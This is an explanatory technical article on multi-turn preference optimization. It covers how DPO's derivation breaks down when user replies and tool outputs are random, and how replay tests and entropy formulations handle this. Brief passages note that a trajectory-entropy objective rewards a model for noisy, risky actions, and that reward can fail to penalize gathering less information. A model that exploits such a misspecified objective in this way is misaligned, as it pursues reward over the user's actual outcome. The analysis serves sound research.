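# Random user replies and tool outputs in multi-turn preference optimization

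## How preference training treats a language model as a decision maker

Preference training comes late in the making of a language model, after the model has learned to predict text. Developers adjust the model with comparisons, which are pairs of outputs in which a judge (a person, another model or an automatic check) has marked the better one. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic recipe. Developers take a model that can already follow instructions, collect comparisons, and use them to fit a reward model, a network that outputs a score for a piece of text. They then train the language model to write text that scores well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduces a simpler method, DPO, which drops the separate reward model and fits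 the language model directly to the comparisons.

Both methods were developed for a single exchange, in which the model receives a prompt, answers it and the episode ends. Lambert lists the lack of state transitions among the core differences between RLHF and ordinary reinforcement learning. In RLHF, prompts come from a dataset, and the model's answer does not affect the next prompt. In a long conversation, or when an agent runs code and reads the result, the model's context also includes user replies or tool outputs, which depend partly on what the model wrote earlier.

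### Two ways to cut up a conversation

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in a loop. The agent picks an action according to its policy, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its state (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). The goal is to maximise expected total reward, which is an average over both the agent's choices and the environment's responses. A decision process formalises this with a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the next state and a reward. For a language model, the obvious state is the history of everything said and returned so far.

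A short customer-support dialogue illustrates the notation. A customer writes $x$, "My parcel hasn't arrived." The model writes $a_1$, "Could you check whether a neighbour took it in?" The customer replies with $o_1$, "Nobody has seen it." The model closes with $a_2$, "I'm sending a replacement today."

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, treat each whole turn as one action. Their agents solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter, so a turn there is a piece of reasoning plus some code, and the observation is whatever the interpreter returns. In the parcel dialogue the first history is $s_1 = x$, the second is $s_2 = (x, a_1, o_1)$, and the trajectory is $\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, a_2)$. The number of turns, $H$, is two. Write $\pi(a_h \mid s_h)$ for the policy's probability of turn $a_h$ and $P(o_h \mid s_h, a_h)$ for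 the environment's probability of observation $o_h$. Given the prompt, the trajectory then has probability

$$p_\pi(\tau \mid x) = \pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\, P(o_1 \mid s_1, a_1)\, \pi(a_2 \mid s_2).$$

Training can change the two factors marked $\pi$ but not the middle one. The model still influences which version of the middle factor applies, because a different question would draw different replies.

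The finer description treats each token (a word or a fragment of one) as an action. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) define the state as all tokens so far and the next state as those tokens plus the chosen one. The transition is deterministic because the current state and the chosen token allow only one next state.

| | Tokens as actions | Turns as actions |
|---|---|---|
| History | All tokens so far | The prompt, the model's turns and the observations so far |
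| Action | One token from the vocabulary | One complete message or tool call |
| Next history | The old history plus the chosen token | The old history plus the turn plus an observation |
| In the parcel dialogue | "Could you" and then "check" always gives "Could you check" | The question about the neighbour may bring "She has it" or "Nobody has seen it" |

Within a single turn the two descriptions agree. A turn's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-probability is their sum, and the same goes for the log of the ratio between two policies. They part at the turn boundary. After the last token of $a_1$ the next thing in the history is the customer's reply, and appending the model's token does not produce it. (Whether that reply counts as random depends on how much of it the history and the turn already fix.)

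This boundary is easy to miss in practice because the training software turns the dialogue into one long string. It does this with what Lambert describes as a chat template, code that marks each message with its role and joins the messages together. The customer's words and the model's words become tokens of the same kind. During instruction tuning, a mask separates them by dropping the user's tokens from the loss, so the model does not learn to write the user's half of the conversation.

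### From comparisons to a utility

A comparison is a yes-or-no fact, and optimisation needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It posits a hidden utility $u$ for each item and makes the probability of preferring one item to another depend on the gap between their utilities. Xiong and colleagues apply it to whole trajectories that start from the same prompt:

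$$\Pr(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(u(\tau^1) - u(\tau^2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

If the utilities are equal, the judge is equally likely to pick either trajectory. A gap of 1 gives the better trajectory about a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. Adding the same constant to both utilities doesn't change these probabilities, and DPO relies heavily on this. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation of human preferences, which seems right.

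The judge here reads two complete dialogues and gives one verdict, without grading the question about the neighbour separately. Developers often instead stop a conversation partway through and compare two candidates for only the next message. When the judge compares whole trajectories, the transcripts can differ in what the customer happened to reply as well as in what the model wrote, and the verdict covers both. The utility can be defined in several ways. For a mathematics agent, Xiong and colleagues set it to 1 when the final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise, or use a score from a learned model. In the token-level version, Rafailov and colleagues define the utility of an answer as a sum of token rewards and put that sum into the same formula.

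### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

Maximising a learned score without restraint goes badly. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for holding the model near its starting point: the reward model is only accurate on text like the text it was fitted to, and an unrestrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard remedy is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

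$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}\right].$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood when training began. With several turns, the KL-regularised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a_h \sim \pi,\; o_h \sim P}\left[\, u(\tau) - \beta \sum_{h=1}^{H} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_h) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_h)\big) \right].$$

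The number $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further to increase utility. The expectation is over both the model's turns and the environment's observations, but the penalty applies only to the model's turns.

### The one-turn solution and the DPO shortcut

With one turn there are no observations, and the problem has an exact answer. Call the whole answer $y$ and fix the prompt. The policy should maximise the average of $u(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over its own answers. Define

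$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{u(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{u(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The normaliser $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the first equation for $u$ and substituting the result into the objective turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

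The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, which scores $\beta \log Z(x)$. This policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{u/\beta}$ and then rescaled. If two possible answers to the parcel complaint are equally likely under the reference model and have utilities 1 and 0, the probability of the better one rises from 50% to 73% at $\beta = 1$, to 88% at $\beta = 0.5$, and to only 55% at $\beta = 5$.

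Computing $Z(x)$ is the obstacle, since the sum covers every answer the model could possibly write. DPO gets around it in three lines. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt, let $\rho_i = \pi^*(y_i \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$ be the factor by which the optimal policy changes the probability of $y_i$. Then

$$u(x,y_i) = \beta \log \rho_i + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad i = 1, 2,$$

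$$u(x,y_1) - u(x,y_2) = \beta \log \rho_1 - \beta \log \rho_2,$$

$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_1 - \beta \log \rho_2\big).$$

The first line is the optimum solved for utility. In the second the normaliser cancels, because both answers share $x$ and so share $Z(x)$. With two different prompts it would stay. The third line is Bradley-Terry with the utilities gone. What remains are probabilities that a language model can compute for any given text, so DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and raises the probability of the verdicts in the data. With $y_w$ for the winning answer and $y_l$ for the losing one, the loss on a single pair is

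$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Each gradient step raises the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's and gives the most weight to pairs that the current model ranks incorrectly.

The log-ratio reward, $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, recovers the utility only up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this loss of information is harmless, because two utilities that differ only by a function of the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. The proof assumes that Bradley-Terry describes the judge and that the reference policy gives every answer nonzero probability. It also applies to the ideal policy, which a real network trained on finitely many pairs will only approximate.

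### Several turns: soft V and soft Q

With two turns, the last one is a one-turn problem again, with $s_2$ as its prompt. The result above therefore gives the best score achievable from $s_2$. Its name is the soft value:

$$V(s_2) = \beta \log \sum_{a_2} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_2 \mid s_2)\, e^{u(s_2, a_2)/\beta}.$$

One step earlier, the model has to judge its first turn before it knows what the customer will reply. The soft Q of a history and a turn is the average of the soft values that might follow:

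$$Q(s_1, a_1) = \mathbb{E}_{o_1 \sim P(\cdot \mid s_1, a_1)}\big[V(s_2)\big] = \sum_{o_1} P(o_1 \mid s_1, a_1)\, V(s_1, a_1, o_1).$$

The first turn is now a one-turn problem too, with $Q$ in the place of utility. Xiong and colleagues, who credit the underlying results to older work on entropy-regularised decision processes, repeat the step backwards through any number of turns:

$$Q(s_h, a_h) = \begin{cases} u(s_H, a_H) & h = H, \\ \mathbb{E}_{o_h \sim P(\cdot \mid s_h, a_h)}\big[V(s_{h+1})\big] & h < H, \end{cases}$$

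$$V(s_h) = \beta \log \sum_{a_h} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)\, e^{Q(s_h, a_h)/\beta},$$

$$\pi^*(a_h \mid s_h) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)\, e^{(Q(s_h, a_h) - V(s_h))/\beta}.$$

The parcel dialogue can illustrate the recursion with some invented numbers. Let $\beta = 1$, and let the reference policy split evenly between two options at every turn. When the model asks about the neighbour, she has the parcel with probability one quarter. If she has it, closing the case is worth 2 and sending a replacement is worth 0. If she doesn't, closing the case is worth 0 and sending a replacement is worth 1. The soft value is then $\log(\tfrac12 e^2 + \tfrac12 e^0) \approx 1.43$ if she has the parcel and $\log(\tfrac12 e^0 + \tfrac12 e^1) \approx 0.62$ if she doesn't, so the soft Q of asking is $\tfrac14 \times 1.43 + \tfrac34 \times 0.62 \approx 0.82$. The model's other option at the first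 turn is to send a replacement immediately, with a soft Q of 0.5. The optimal policy therefore asks about the neighbour 58% of the time, up from 50% under the reference policy, and the soft value of the opening complaint is about 0.67.

That calculation uses two kinds of average. Over the model's own options, the soft value is the logarithm of an average of exponentials, which leans towards the better option. Here it is 1.43, which lies between the plain average of 2 and 0 and their maximum. It is called "soft" because it is a softened maximum. Over the customer's replies, the calculation uses an ordinary average, weighting each reply by its actual probability. The model can shift its own choices towards good outcomes, though this increases the KL divergence, but it cannot influence whether the neighbour has the parcel.

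In the token-level process the second kind of average disappears. Only one next history is possible, so Rafailov and colleagues write

$$Q_{\mathrm{tok}}(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + V(s_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for one token and no expectation stands in front of the last term. (When the token ends the text, the last term drops out.) Their Q also differs from Xiong's in bookkeeping, since it absorbs the reference term. Adding $\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)$ to a Q in Xiong's convention gives one in theirs, with the same soft value and the same optimal policy. Anyone comparing the two papers line by line needs that conversion, or the formulas will seem to disagree.

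The notation allows us to treat everything after the first message in the parcel dialogue as the answer $y$ in the one-turn DPO loss. Xiong and colleagues report that earlier work did much the same with tool-using models, so that external messages entered the loss as if the model had written them. In the parcel dialogue, $y$ would include the customer's reply, the sum in $Z(x)$ would range over replies customers might write, and the optimum would rescale the probabilities of those replies along with the model's. The derivations above used Bradley-Terry, the KL penalty, the normaliser and its cancellation, and the value of the next history. Which of these steps relied on the model writing every token?

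## When a user reply or tool output counts as random

The soft Q averages over the observations that might follow a turn, which changes nothing if only one observation can follow. A transition is stochastic at a history $s$ and an action $a$ when they can lead to different observations, so that $P(o \mid s, a)$ lies strictly between 0 and 1 for some $o$. It is deterministic when one observation has probability 1. In the formulation of Xiong and colleagues, $P$ depends only on $s$ and $a$. Anything else that influences the reply therefore counts as chance, even if someone outside the conversation knows it.

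### Unknown answers, hidden goals and the model's own sampling

Suppose a model writes a program to find the 10,000th prime number. The model may be unable to predict the result, but a working interpreter returns 104,729 every time, so the transition is deterministic. More training could remove the model's uncertainty about this result, but not about how a fair coin will land.

A user's goal is harder to place. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, studied simulated customers in the τ-bench family, a set of benchmarks in which one language model plays the customer and another plays the support agent. Each simulated customer has a private blueprint with a persona, a goal, and the facts the customer does and doesn't know. The goal stays the same throughout, so from the customer's side nothing about it is random. The agent's history omits it, though, and several goals may fit the same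 history. With $g$ for the hidden goal,

$$P(o \mid s, a) = \sum_g \Pr(g \mid s)\, P(o \mid s, a, g).$$

Even if every goal fixes its own reply, the sum can spread probability over several replies. In the parcel dialogue, for example, the neighbour either has the parcel or doesn't before the customer types anything, and the probability of one quarter is taken over all the customers who might open with that complaint. As the conversation reveals more, $\Pr(g \mid s)$ narrows and the replies get easier to predict. If a training set contains only one customer for a given opening message, the model can memorize that customer's goal, and a transition that is random in deployment becomes deterministic in training.

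Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, distinguish several sources of variation in an agent's run. The decoder draws tokens at random, the servers that run the model add small numerical differences, and databases, web pages or users respond differently to the same request. Token draws and numerical noise in the trained model belong to $\pi$, and only the outside responses belong to $P$. If two runs of the parcel dialogue end differently after the model asked about the neighbour in one and sent a replacement in the other, the difference is not evidence of a stochastic transition, because the model's actions differed.

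### Some hard cases

A code interpreter is deterministic if the program doesn't read the clock, draw unseeded random numbers or call the network, and if the earlier code in the history determines everything in the interpreter's memory. A time limit can still make the output random, because a slow program may finish on an idle machine and time out on a busy one. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used ten simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs had to come from the model.

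Fixing a sandbox's random seed does not always have the same effect. *GPUSimBench* (2026) tested robotics simulators with fixed seeds and no deliberate randomisation. Repeating the whole experiment gave identical aggregate results in Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, but different ones in MuJoCo Playground. Even when fixing the seed works, the model trains against only one set of random outcomes and can learn, for example, that the third request always fails. If the seed changes between episodes and the history doesn't show it, it acts like a hidden goal.

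A live search engine is random given the history, since the same query may return different pages next week. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a position paper, also lists A/B tests and personalisation as causes. Including the date in the history would account for some of this variation, but the history still wouldn't determine which version of a page the model gets.

A flaky API is a clearer case because identical calls sometimes succeed and sometimes time out. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists latency, rate limits and unstable responses as sources of variance in the environment. A rate-limit error is random if other customers' traffic caused it, but predictable from the history if the model's own earlier calls used up the quota.

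A language model that plays the user at temperature 1 samples its words, so its replies are normally stochastic. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, which should make each reply a fixed function of the conversation and the private blueprint. In practice, hosted models still vary at temperature 0. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) attributes this variation to rounding in computer arithmetic and to the way servers batch requests, and reports that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed replays exactly. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 tasks flipped between pass and fail across two runs of the same coding model at temperature 0. These flips occurred on the first attempt, before the simulated user could intervene, but a model playing the user on similar servers would presumably vary about as much. Even if its replies were perfectly repeatable, the simulated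 user would still have a hidden goal.

A second agent that is also learning doesn't really fit either label. At any one moment its current policy fixes a distribution over replies, and $P$ can describe that. After the agent's next update the distribution is different. Every version of the agent might be deterministic, and a dataset collected over many updates would still contain different replies to the same history and turn. Averaging over those replies would describe an agent that never existed. The recursion for the soft Q assumes one fixed $P$, so the trouble here is that $P$ moves. (An agent that adapts only to what happens within the conversation causes no such trouble, because the history contains what it adapts to.)

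### Variety of wording and variance of value

Human replies nearly always vary in wording. "Nobody has seen it" and "No, none of them have it" are different observations, so the transition is stochastic by the letter of the definition. But the model has the same options after either one, and the same prospects. The quantity that matters for training is the variance in the value of the next history:

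$$\operatorname{Var}_{o \sim P(\cdot \mid s, a)}\big[V(s, a, o)\big].$$

If the standard deviation of the next soft value is zero, every possible reply leads to the same soft value, which equals $Q(s,a)$, so averaging over replies makes no difference. In the parcel dialogue, the next soft value is 1.43 with probability one quarter and 0.62 otherwise, so its standard deviation is about 0.35. Adding a hundred paraphrases of each answer would not change that figure. If a refund depends on proof of identity, a single "No" from the customer when the model asks for it could move the value much further. The realised value is 0.61 above the soft Q when the neighbour has the parcel and 0.20 below it when she doesn't. The sum of such gaps over the turns is the environment residual.

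Treating paraphrases as harmless assumes that the model interprets them the same way. The soft value depends on what the reference policy tends to do next, so a phrasing that the policy often misinterprets has a lower value than a paraphrase it usually interprets correctly.

Jain and Sandhu's results fit this distinction rather well. They kept the support agent fixed (GPT-5.5) and had another model grade the simulated customers against their instructions. The most common fault was volunteering information before the agent asked for it (480 cases). The agent's pass rate was only 0.043 lower on average when this happened, and the median effect was slightly positive. Straying from the goal was rarer (134 cases) and was associated with a 0.515 drop in pass rate. These figures compare different runs, so some of the gap may reflect harder tasks. Among successful runs, the agent also made 1.06 fewer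 tool calls when the customer disclosed too much, an effect the task reward did not capture. A model trained on such runs would get the same reward for gathering less information.

### The replay test

The spread can be measured directly. A tester saves the complete state just before one of the model's turns, including any databases and the simulated user's memory. The tester then inserts the same turn each time, lets the environment reply afresh, and lets the model carry on to the end. It takes several replies, and several continuations from each reply, because the variance of the final utility has two parts:

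$$\operatorname{Var}(u \mid s, a) = \operatorname{Var}_{o}\big(\mathbb{E}[u \mid s, a, o]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[\operatorname{Var}(u \mid s, a, o)\big].$$

The first part comes from the reply to this turn, and the second from everything afterwards, including the model's own sampling. With one continuation per reply, the tester cannot tell them apart.

In the parcel dialogue, the model's own choices can account for roughly nine tenths of the variance in utility. Suppose the reference policy continues after the question about the neighbour, choosing evenly between closing the case and sending a replacement. The average utility is 1 if the neighbour has the parcel and 0.5 if she doesn't. The customer's reply then contributes a variance of about 0.05, and the model's random choice on its last turn contributes about 0.44. (These averages depend on the policy that continues the dialogue and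 leave out the KL penalty, so they only approximate soft values.) Dividing the variance in the same way for all of the environment's draws after a fixed prompt gives the luck share.

When restarting the simulator, the tester needs a new random seed, because restoring the old one could reproduce the old reply. Restoring the user's private goal $g$ measures $P(o \mid s, a, g)$ for that goal only. To measure $P(o \mid s, a)$, the tester needs to draw new goals that fit the history. The tester also can't rely on recorded responses for the rest of the run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a canned list is insufficient once the agent asks different questions.

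Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, built most of what is required for the replay test. Their system, DIVERT, saves the full state before each user turn, restores it later and continues with another reply. It generates three candidate replies and keeps the one least similar to the original, because its purpose is to find failures. That shows how far a reply can push a conversation, which may be much further than replies usually do. In one variant, the simulated user continued naturally from the saved point, which comes close to the replay test. The published comparison for that variant counts tasks with at least one failure (75, against 78 for complete reruns) and doesn't give the spread from a single history.

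### How much repeated runs vary

Most published figures come from complete reruns, which mix the model's variation with the environment's. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software issues, with ten runs per configuration. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature 0 didn't remove the variation. They name both the software that runs the model and the environment as causes, but don't separate their effects. The timing suggests that differences usually start with the model. For one model at temperature 0, the median first difference came at token 56. In one printed example, two runs diverge at token 94, in the reasoning before the first tool call.

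*SaaS-Bench* (2026) comes closer to isolating the model. The testers reset its business software to an identical state before each run, and one model's scores on the same task still ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 over three runs. The model is the more likely source of this variation, but the paper's conclusion that the environment cannot be responsible is slightly too strong, since a reset fixes the starting state but not the timing of everything afterwards.

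A benchmark's average can stay nearly constant across runs while many individual results change. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one coding agent had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point index, yet 16 of 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. Scoring also adds noise. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three complete reruns gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points for two models, and repeating only the judging, on fixed trajectories, gave 0.95 and 0.79. This scoring noise belongs to the utility, and neither $\pi$ nor $P$ accounts for it.

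*Lost in Simulation* (2026) has the most suggestive numbers on simulated users. The same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.8% of the time with GPT-4o as the user and 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, but the standard deviation rose from 1.2 to 3.3. Some of that increase probably comes from the users' replies, although a different user can also make the agent's own behavior vary more.

Swapping the user model is a different experiment because it replaces one $P$ with another. Jain and Sandhu found that the fixed agent's mean reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 across seven user models, with one run per task. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports much less variation across user models, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4 points on its two scores.

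Counts of simulator errors depend on what each study treats as an error. *AURA* (2025) found that the simulated user strayed from its instructions in 11 of 50 airline conversations, though this didn't necessarily make the task fail. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) counted only errors serious enough to block success and found them in 4 of 194 conversations. Simulated users seem to deviate often but only occasionally in ways that change the outcome, so counting all deviations would overstate the variance in value.

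### Spread from the model's last turn

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) ran something like the reverse of the replay test, holding the history fixed and resampling the action. They used AgentClinic, a benchmark in which a doctor agent interviews a simulated patient, can order tests, and gives a final diagnosis. For each model, they took 10 finished runs on each of 20 scenarios, rebuilt the doctor's context up to the final turn, sampled the diagnosis ten more times from the same model, and graded the results.

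| Doctor model | All ten diagnoses graded alike | Between 20% and 80% graded correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% of runs | 28% of runs |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 61% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 3% |

The patient's answers and the test results were identical across the ten samples, so they cannot explain the disagreement. An inconsistent grader could explain a little of it, but GPT-5.6-Terra's 95% suggests the grader was fairly consistent.

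Gill and colleagues chose only scenarios in which a model had both succeeded and failed, so the problem looks more common in their sample than it is on the benchmark as a whole. For the three weaker models, 112 to 150 of the 214 scenarios qualified. Where all ten diagnoses agreed, the earlier conversation had largely determined the outcome, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the doctor's questions from that of the patient's answers.

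No user reply or tool output follows the diagnosis, so the final turn is a one-turn problem that DPO's derivation covers, even if the model's diagnoses vary widely. Training can reduce that variation by making the better diagnosis more probable.

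## Trajectory entropy, causal entropy and optimism about chance

At every turn before the last, training needs a rule for scoring the model's choice when chance partly decides what follows. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who wanted to infer the reward behind someone's observed behaviour, faced this problem well before anyone trained a chat model.

Many rewards and many policies can fit the same recorded behaviour. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models how people drive and navigate, and chooses among the candidates using the principle of maximum entropy. This principle selects the most uncertain distribution that matches the observations, because it adds the fewest assumptions. Entropy, $\mathcal{H}(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures the uncertainty. It is zero when one outcome is certain and $\log n$ when $n$ outcomes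 are equally likely. (The KL penalty is closely related, since penalising divergence from a uniform distribution is the same as rewarding entropy, up to a constant.) But a driver's trajectory depends on both the driver's choices and chance events on the road, so the modeller has to decide which of these sources of uncertainty to count.

### What trajectory entropy counts

The chain rule of probability splits the entropy of a whole interaction into two sums:

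$$\mathcal{H}(\tau \mid x) = \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{H}(P(\cdot \mid s_h, a_h))\big]}_{\text{transition entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_h))\big]}_{\text{causal entropy}}.$$

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) derives this split with an extra discount factor that gives later steps less weight. Transition entropy is the environment's contribution. Causal entropy is the uncertainty of the model's choices, each measured given the information available to the model when it made that choice.

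In the parcel dialogue, the reference policy's even choices give a causal entropy of $\log 2 + \tfrac12 \log 2 \approx 1.04$, since only half of the runs reach a second choice. The customer's reply, which occurs only in those runs, adds a transition entropy of about 0.28. If customers can phrase each of the two answers in 100 equally likely ways, the transition entropy rises by $\tfrac12 \log 100 \approx 2.30$, while the causal entropy stays at 1.04.

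A trainer who maximises $\mathbb{E}[u(\tau)] + \beta \mathcal{H}(\tau \mid x)$ pays the model for those phrasings. Working backwards through the turns, the value of an action becomes

$$Q_{\mathrm{noise}}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[V_{\mathrm{noise}}(s, a, o)\big] + \beta\, \mathcal{H}(P(\cdot \mid s, a)).$$

The last term is a bonus for noisy outcomes. With 100 phrasings and $\beta = 1$, it adds 4.6 to the value of asking, which is more than any outcome in the dialogue is worth, even though the phrasings make no difference to the customer or the case. Gleave and Toyer also warn that maximising the entropy of the full trajectory biases an agent towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky results. If transitions are deterministic, the bonus is zero everywhere, and maximising trajectory entropy is the same as maximising causal entropy.

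### Why Ziebart changed the formulation

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, argued that the older approach suits only settings in which all the relevant information is available from the start. An agent in a random environment learns each state after acting, so later states cannot influence earlier actions. They replaced the usual conditional probability of the actions given the states with a causally conditioned one:

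$$\prod_t \Pr(a_t \mid s_{1:T}, a_{1:t-1}) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \prod_t \Pr(a_t \mid s_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1}).$$

Causal entropy differs from ordinary conditional entropy only in that it conditions on the states seen so far, $s_{1:t}$, instead of the entire sequence, $s_{1:T}$. Conditioning on later states can make a choice look more certain than it was. For example, a customer's answer about the neighbour reveals that the model asked, which removes the uncertainty about the model's first turn even though the model was choosing between two options at the time. Causal entropy keeps that uncertainty, so it is never smaller than ordinary conditional entropy.

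For random dynamics, the 2008 approach sums over possible futures, weighting each by its probability and its exponentiated reward. Ziebart and colleagues gave two reasons for abandoning it. First, the maximum causal entropy model guarantees the smallest worst-case log loss (minus the log of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened) when states arrive one at a time from a known process. Maximising joint or conditional entropy and then summing out the future states does not guarantee this. Second, the causal model is linked to decision theory, because replacing its softened maximum over actions with an ordinary maximum gives standard value iteration, the textbook method for finding an optimal policy under chance.

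The 2010 paper also tests the causal entropy method on a simulated helicopter. From five imperfect demonstrations of hovering, the method learned a controller that performed at least as well as the demonstrations, while an earlier method, maximum margin planning, performed poorly. The experiment doesn't include the 2008 formulation, so it offers little evidence about which entropy to use, and the case for causal entropy remains mostly mathematical.

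Another argument for causal entropy comes from interactions that never end. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024) study very large populations of interacting agents in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework*. They point out that a distribution over infinite paths is generally ill-defined for this purpose. Causal entropy avoids this problem because it requires only a policy and its long-run visit frequencies. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) still build on it for the same kind of problem in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*. Conversations end, so for language models the case for causal entropy rests on the arguments about random replies.

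### The tilted trajectory distribution

Preference training has a reference policy, and the one-turn solution suggests an obvious formula for whole interactions. Treat the trajectory as if it were a single answer, and reweight it by its utility:

$$p_{\mathrm{tilt}}(\tau \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau \mid x)\, e^{u(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the distribution over trajectories that the reference policy produces in the real environment, and $Z(x)$ is the normaliser, now summed over trajectories.

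If every transition is deterministic, this distribution is just the optimal policy written out at full length. Multiply the optimal policy's turn probabilities together:

$$\prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi^*(a_h \mid s_h) = \left[\prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)\right] \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \big(Q(s_h, a_h) - V(s_h)\big)\right).$$

With only one possible next history, $Q(s_h, a_h) = V(s_{h+1})$ for every turn before the last, so each $Q$ cancels the following $V$. This leaves the final utility minus the value of the prompt, $u(\tau) - V(s_1)$, in the exponent, and the product equals $p_{\mathrm{tilt}}$ with $Z(x) = e^{V(s_1)/\beta}$. Sampling turn by turn from the optimal policy is therefore equivalent to sampling whole trajectories from the tilted distribution. Gleave and Toyer prove the matching result for the entropy version.

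Random observations break the cancellation, because $Q(s_h, a_h)$ is then an average over next histories and $V(s_{h+1})$ is the value of the one that happened. The tilted distribution still has conditional probabilities at each step. Writing $\tilde V$ and $\tilde Q$ for the values that belong to it,

$$p_{\mathrm{tilt}}(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(\tilde Q(s,a) - \tilde V(s))/\beta},$$

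$$p_{\mathrm{tilt}}(o \mid s, a) = P(o \mid s, a)\, e^{(\tilde V(s,a,o) - \tilde Q(s,a))/\beta}.$$

The first line looks like the familiar optimal policy. The second line makes customer replies that lead to good histories more likely and other replies less likely. A developer can train a model to follow the first line, but nobody can train customers to reply as the second line requires.

### Two ways to carry a value back

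In reinforcement learning, a backup is the formula that turns the values of possible next histories into the value of the action before them. The causal and tilted backups are

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim P}\big[V(s,a,o)\big], \qquad \tilde Q(s,a) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{o \sim P}\big[e^{\tilde V(s,a,o)/\beta}\big].$$

The causal backup comes from working out how well the model can do on average. The tilted backup comes from summing the weights $e^{u/\beta}$ of every trajectory that passes through the action. Both use the same softened maximum over the model's own turns, but the tilted backup also applies it to the environment's turns.

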